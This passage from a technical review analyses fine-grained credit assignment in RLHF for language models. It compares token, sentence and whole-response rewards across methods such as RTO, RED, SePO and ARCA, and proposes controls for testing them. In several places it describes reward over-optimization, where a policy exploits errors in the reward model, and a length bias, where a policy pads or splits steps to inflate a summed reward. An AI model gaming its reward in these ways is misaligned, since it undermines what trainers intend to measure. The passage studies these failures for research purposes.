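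The main argument for assigning credit to sentences is stability. Over the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.0013 from step to step with sentence credit, 0.0062 with token credit and 0.0113 with ordinary PPO. The reported spreads are 0.022, 0.023 and 0.034, far larger than the differences between these averages. Late in training the three averages were close, at 0.0087, 0.0095 and 0.0111. The model trained with token credit drifted furthest from the starting model, which fits the worry about noise, but it also ended with a higher training reward than the one trained with sentence credit.

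Neither experiment tests Backus and Gilbert's trade-off, because it concerns how accurately the data determine a quantity. RTO's sentence rewards are sums of the same estimated token rewards, given later, and the delay can't remove any noise from the total. A proper test would fit separate reward models for tokens, sentences and whole responses to the same judgments, then repeat this with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons. Inverse-problem theory predicts that coarse units will do best when there are few judgments and that finer ones will catch up as the number grows. No one has tested this prediction on language models.

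### Three ways to fail

A run with token rewards may fail because the inversion amplified noise, because the assumption that fills in the null space is biased, or because of ordinary over-optimization, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. These causes should produce different symptoms.

| Cause | What we would see | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified noise | Token rewards and results that change between refits, and improve with more judgments | Refit the rewards on a different half of the judgments |
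| Biased assumption | The same failure in every run, however many judgments there are | Keep the judgments and change the assumption |
| Over-optimization | Training reward that rises while independent judges see no improvement | Use a fresh judge, and check whether a last-token reward fails too |

**Attention shares** seem to have failed because of bias. Li and colleagues tested the method of Chan and colleagues, which divides a response's score in proportion to the reward model's attention, in six combinations of task, base model and training algorithm. In all six, the training reward was lower than in the matching single-reward run. On Nectar questions with Llama 3, GPT-4 preferred the trained model in 28.0 percent of cases and the starting model in 52.5 percent. Over-optimization would have raised the training reward, and noise would probably not have lowered it in all six runs.

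Chen and colleagues report a more severe failure at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, about three times their usual setting. They trained one model with attention shares and another with SCAR, which uses Shapley values. In both runs, the training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while the policy kept moving away from the starting model. With attention shares, this drift had large spikes after about 450 steps. S2T-RLHF remained stable at the same learning rate.

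They attribute the collapse to noise that fine-grained credit amplified. The falling reward rules out over-optimization, but the case for noise is weaker. Attention shares can't give any token more than the response's score, so they can't magnify an error the way division by a small singular value does. A biased assignment combined with large steps would look much the same, and one illustrative run per method isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

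**Over-optimization** probably explains some of RED's results. On questions with Llama 3, RED raised the training reward from 3.97 to 5.63, but GPT-4's lead barely changed. Better placement of credit lets a policy raise its reward-model score faster, including where that score is wrong. The collapse of DPO and SimPO under long training suggests that whole-response training has the same problem.

RED also failed in a test with two goals. On SafeRLHF, Li and colleagues rewarded helpfulness and penalized harm equally, so the objective was half the difference between the two scores. Computed from the published averages, the objective was 0.28 for the LLaMA starting model, 0.24 after training with RLOO alone and 0.11 after RLOO with RED, so the policy was failing to optimize its reward rather than over-optimizing it. Adding RED raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27, but it also raised the harm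 score from 0.85 to 2.05 and lowered the share of safe responses from 44 to 37 percent.

RLOO compares each response with others to the same prompt and has no critic. If the implementation adds up all later rewards without discounting or truncating them, shaping can change the noise in the updates but not their average, so noise would be the best explanation for this failure.

Solution length affects the total reward when a method adds up step rewards that don't have to match a fixed total. If a process reward model gives every acceptable step 0.8, a ten-step solution earns 8 and a twenty-step solution earns 16, so the policy gains by splitting steps or repeating safe ones. This bias comes from the rule for combining rewards and occurs even when every step score is accurate, so more judgments would not remove it. Rewarding each step for the change in predicted success avoids the bias, because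 the total then doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Token rewards from log-ratios can also affect response length, even though RTO includes a whole-response score partly to control it. In the rerun with Gemma 2, RTO scored 1.8 points higher than DPO on the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 measure but 1.3 points lower on the length-controlled one, as would be expected if RTO's answers were longer.

Some failures remain unexplained. SePO trains only on selected tokens, those with the highest DPO rewards in preferred responses and the lowest in rejected ones. Zhou and colleagues found that with Llama 3, it fell more than 1.5 points short of T-REG's gain over DPO on both benchmarks. With Gemma 2, it degenerated so badly, despite extensive tuning, that they could not report scores.

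Sensitivity to settings is also hard to judge. TGDPO's Arena-Hard score stayed between 33.9 and 34.3 as α went from 0.5 to 2. For RED, Li and colleagues found that the best mix of token rewards and whole-response reward varied between tasks and took several experiments to find. Extra tuning can create an apparent gain. If three settings are equally good and each benchmark score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

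### Token weights that degenerate

*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) studied a failure that involves no reward model. The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. They used LoRA, which saves resources by freezing the model and training only small added matrices, together called an adapter. Each token-weighting rule gave every token a nonnegative score, then divided the scores by their sum so that the weights in a response added up to 1.

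The table shows the results on 200 test problems. The effective share of tokens is 1/(T Σw²), which is 100 percent when all T weights are equal. For a response of 500 tokens, a share of 5 percent means about 25 tokens get nearly all the credit.

| Basis of the token weights | Effective share | Correct with one answer | Correct in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 100% | 62.0% | 67.5% |
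| How unlikely the token was | 5.2% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Drop in uncertainty after the token | 7.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Change in the token's probability since training began | 5.5% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Change that the adapter makes to the hidden state (ARCA) | 33.4% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

Lafuente-Mercado argues that LoRA keeps the model close to its starting point, so the differences between tokens are tiny. Dividing by a tiny sum can then turn meaningless differences into large weights. If a small constant added to each score is much larger than the score itself, the weights become nearly equal instead. Turning meaningless differences into large weights resembles division by a small singular value, although this method never inverts any judgments.

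The experiment clearly shows the concentration but doesn't establish its cause. It has no run that trains all the model's parameters, and weights based on unlikely tokens would be concentrated in almost any language model, because most tokens are easy to predict. Concentration also doesn't reliably hurt performance, since the rule based on uncertainty put its credit on a small share of tokens and had the best score with four answers.

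ARCA's weights are less concentrated, but they measure where the adapter changes the model, not whether the change helped. Equal weights still did best with one answer. With one seed and 200 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only the ten-point gap between equal weights and weights on unlikely tokens is large relative to this error. Cutting the adapter's rank to a quarter lowered ARCA's accuracy by 8 points, which is more than most of the differences between rules.

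The reward here checks the answer exactly, so there was no reward model to exploit and no recovered reward to amplify. The remaining explanations are a poor choice of rule and ordinary training noise. The result also makes it harder to compare units, because Chen and colleagues trained with LoRA while Zhong and colleagues updated the whole model.

### Controls with misplaced credit

A stricter control than RED's noise test would keep the total reward of each response and remove all useful information about location. A trainer could compare the proposed method with three versions:

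- **Equal shares** give each token the same part of the score. They test whether dense rewards help by themselves.
- **Shuffled rewards** move the method's token rewards to random positions within the response. They keep the total and the mix of large and small rewards.
- **A wrong potential** takes Φ from a model trained on shuffled preference labels, with the last token correcting the total. Its errors are consistent, so they don't average out.

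The third version matters because a shuffled reward depends on words later in the response, which can bias the updates. A wrong potential depends only on the prefix, so it leaves the best policy unchanged and affects only how easily training finds that policy. All versions should use the same critic, reward model, tuning budget and computing time.

If the proposed method beats all three, where it places credit helps training. That placement could still reflect the expected final result instead of the judge's local rewards, and telling these apart requires rewards that the experimenter has planted. The comparison also needs repeated runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, detecting a 2-point difference at two standard errors takes eight runs of each version.
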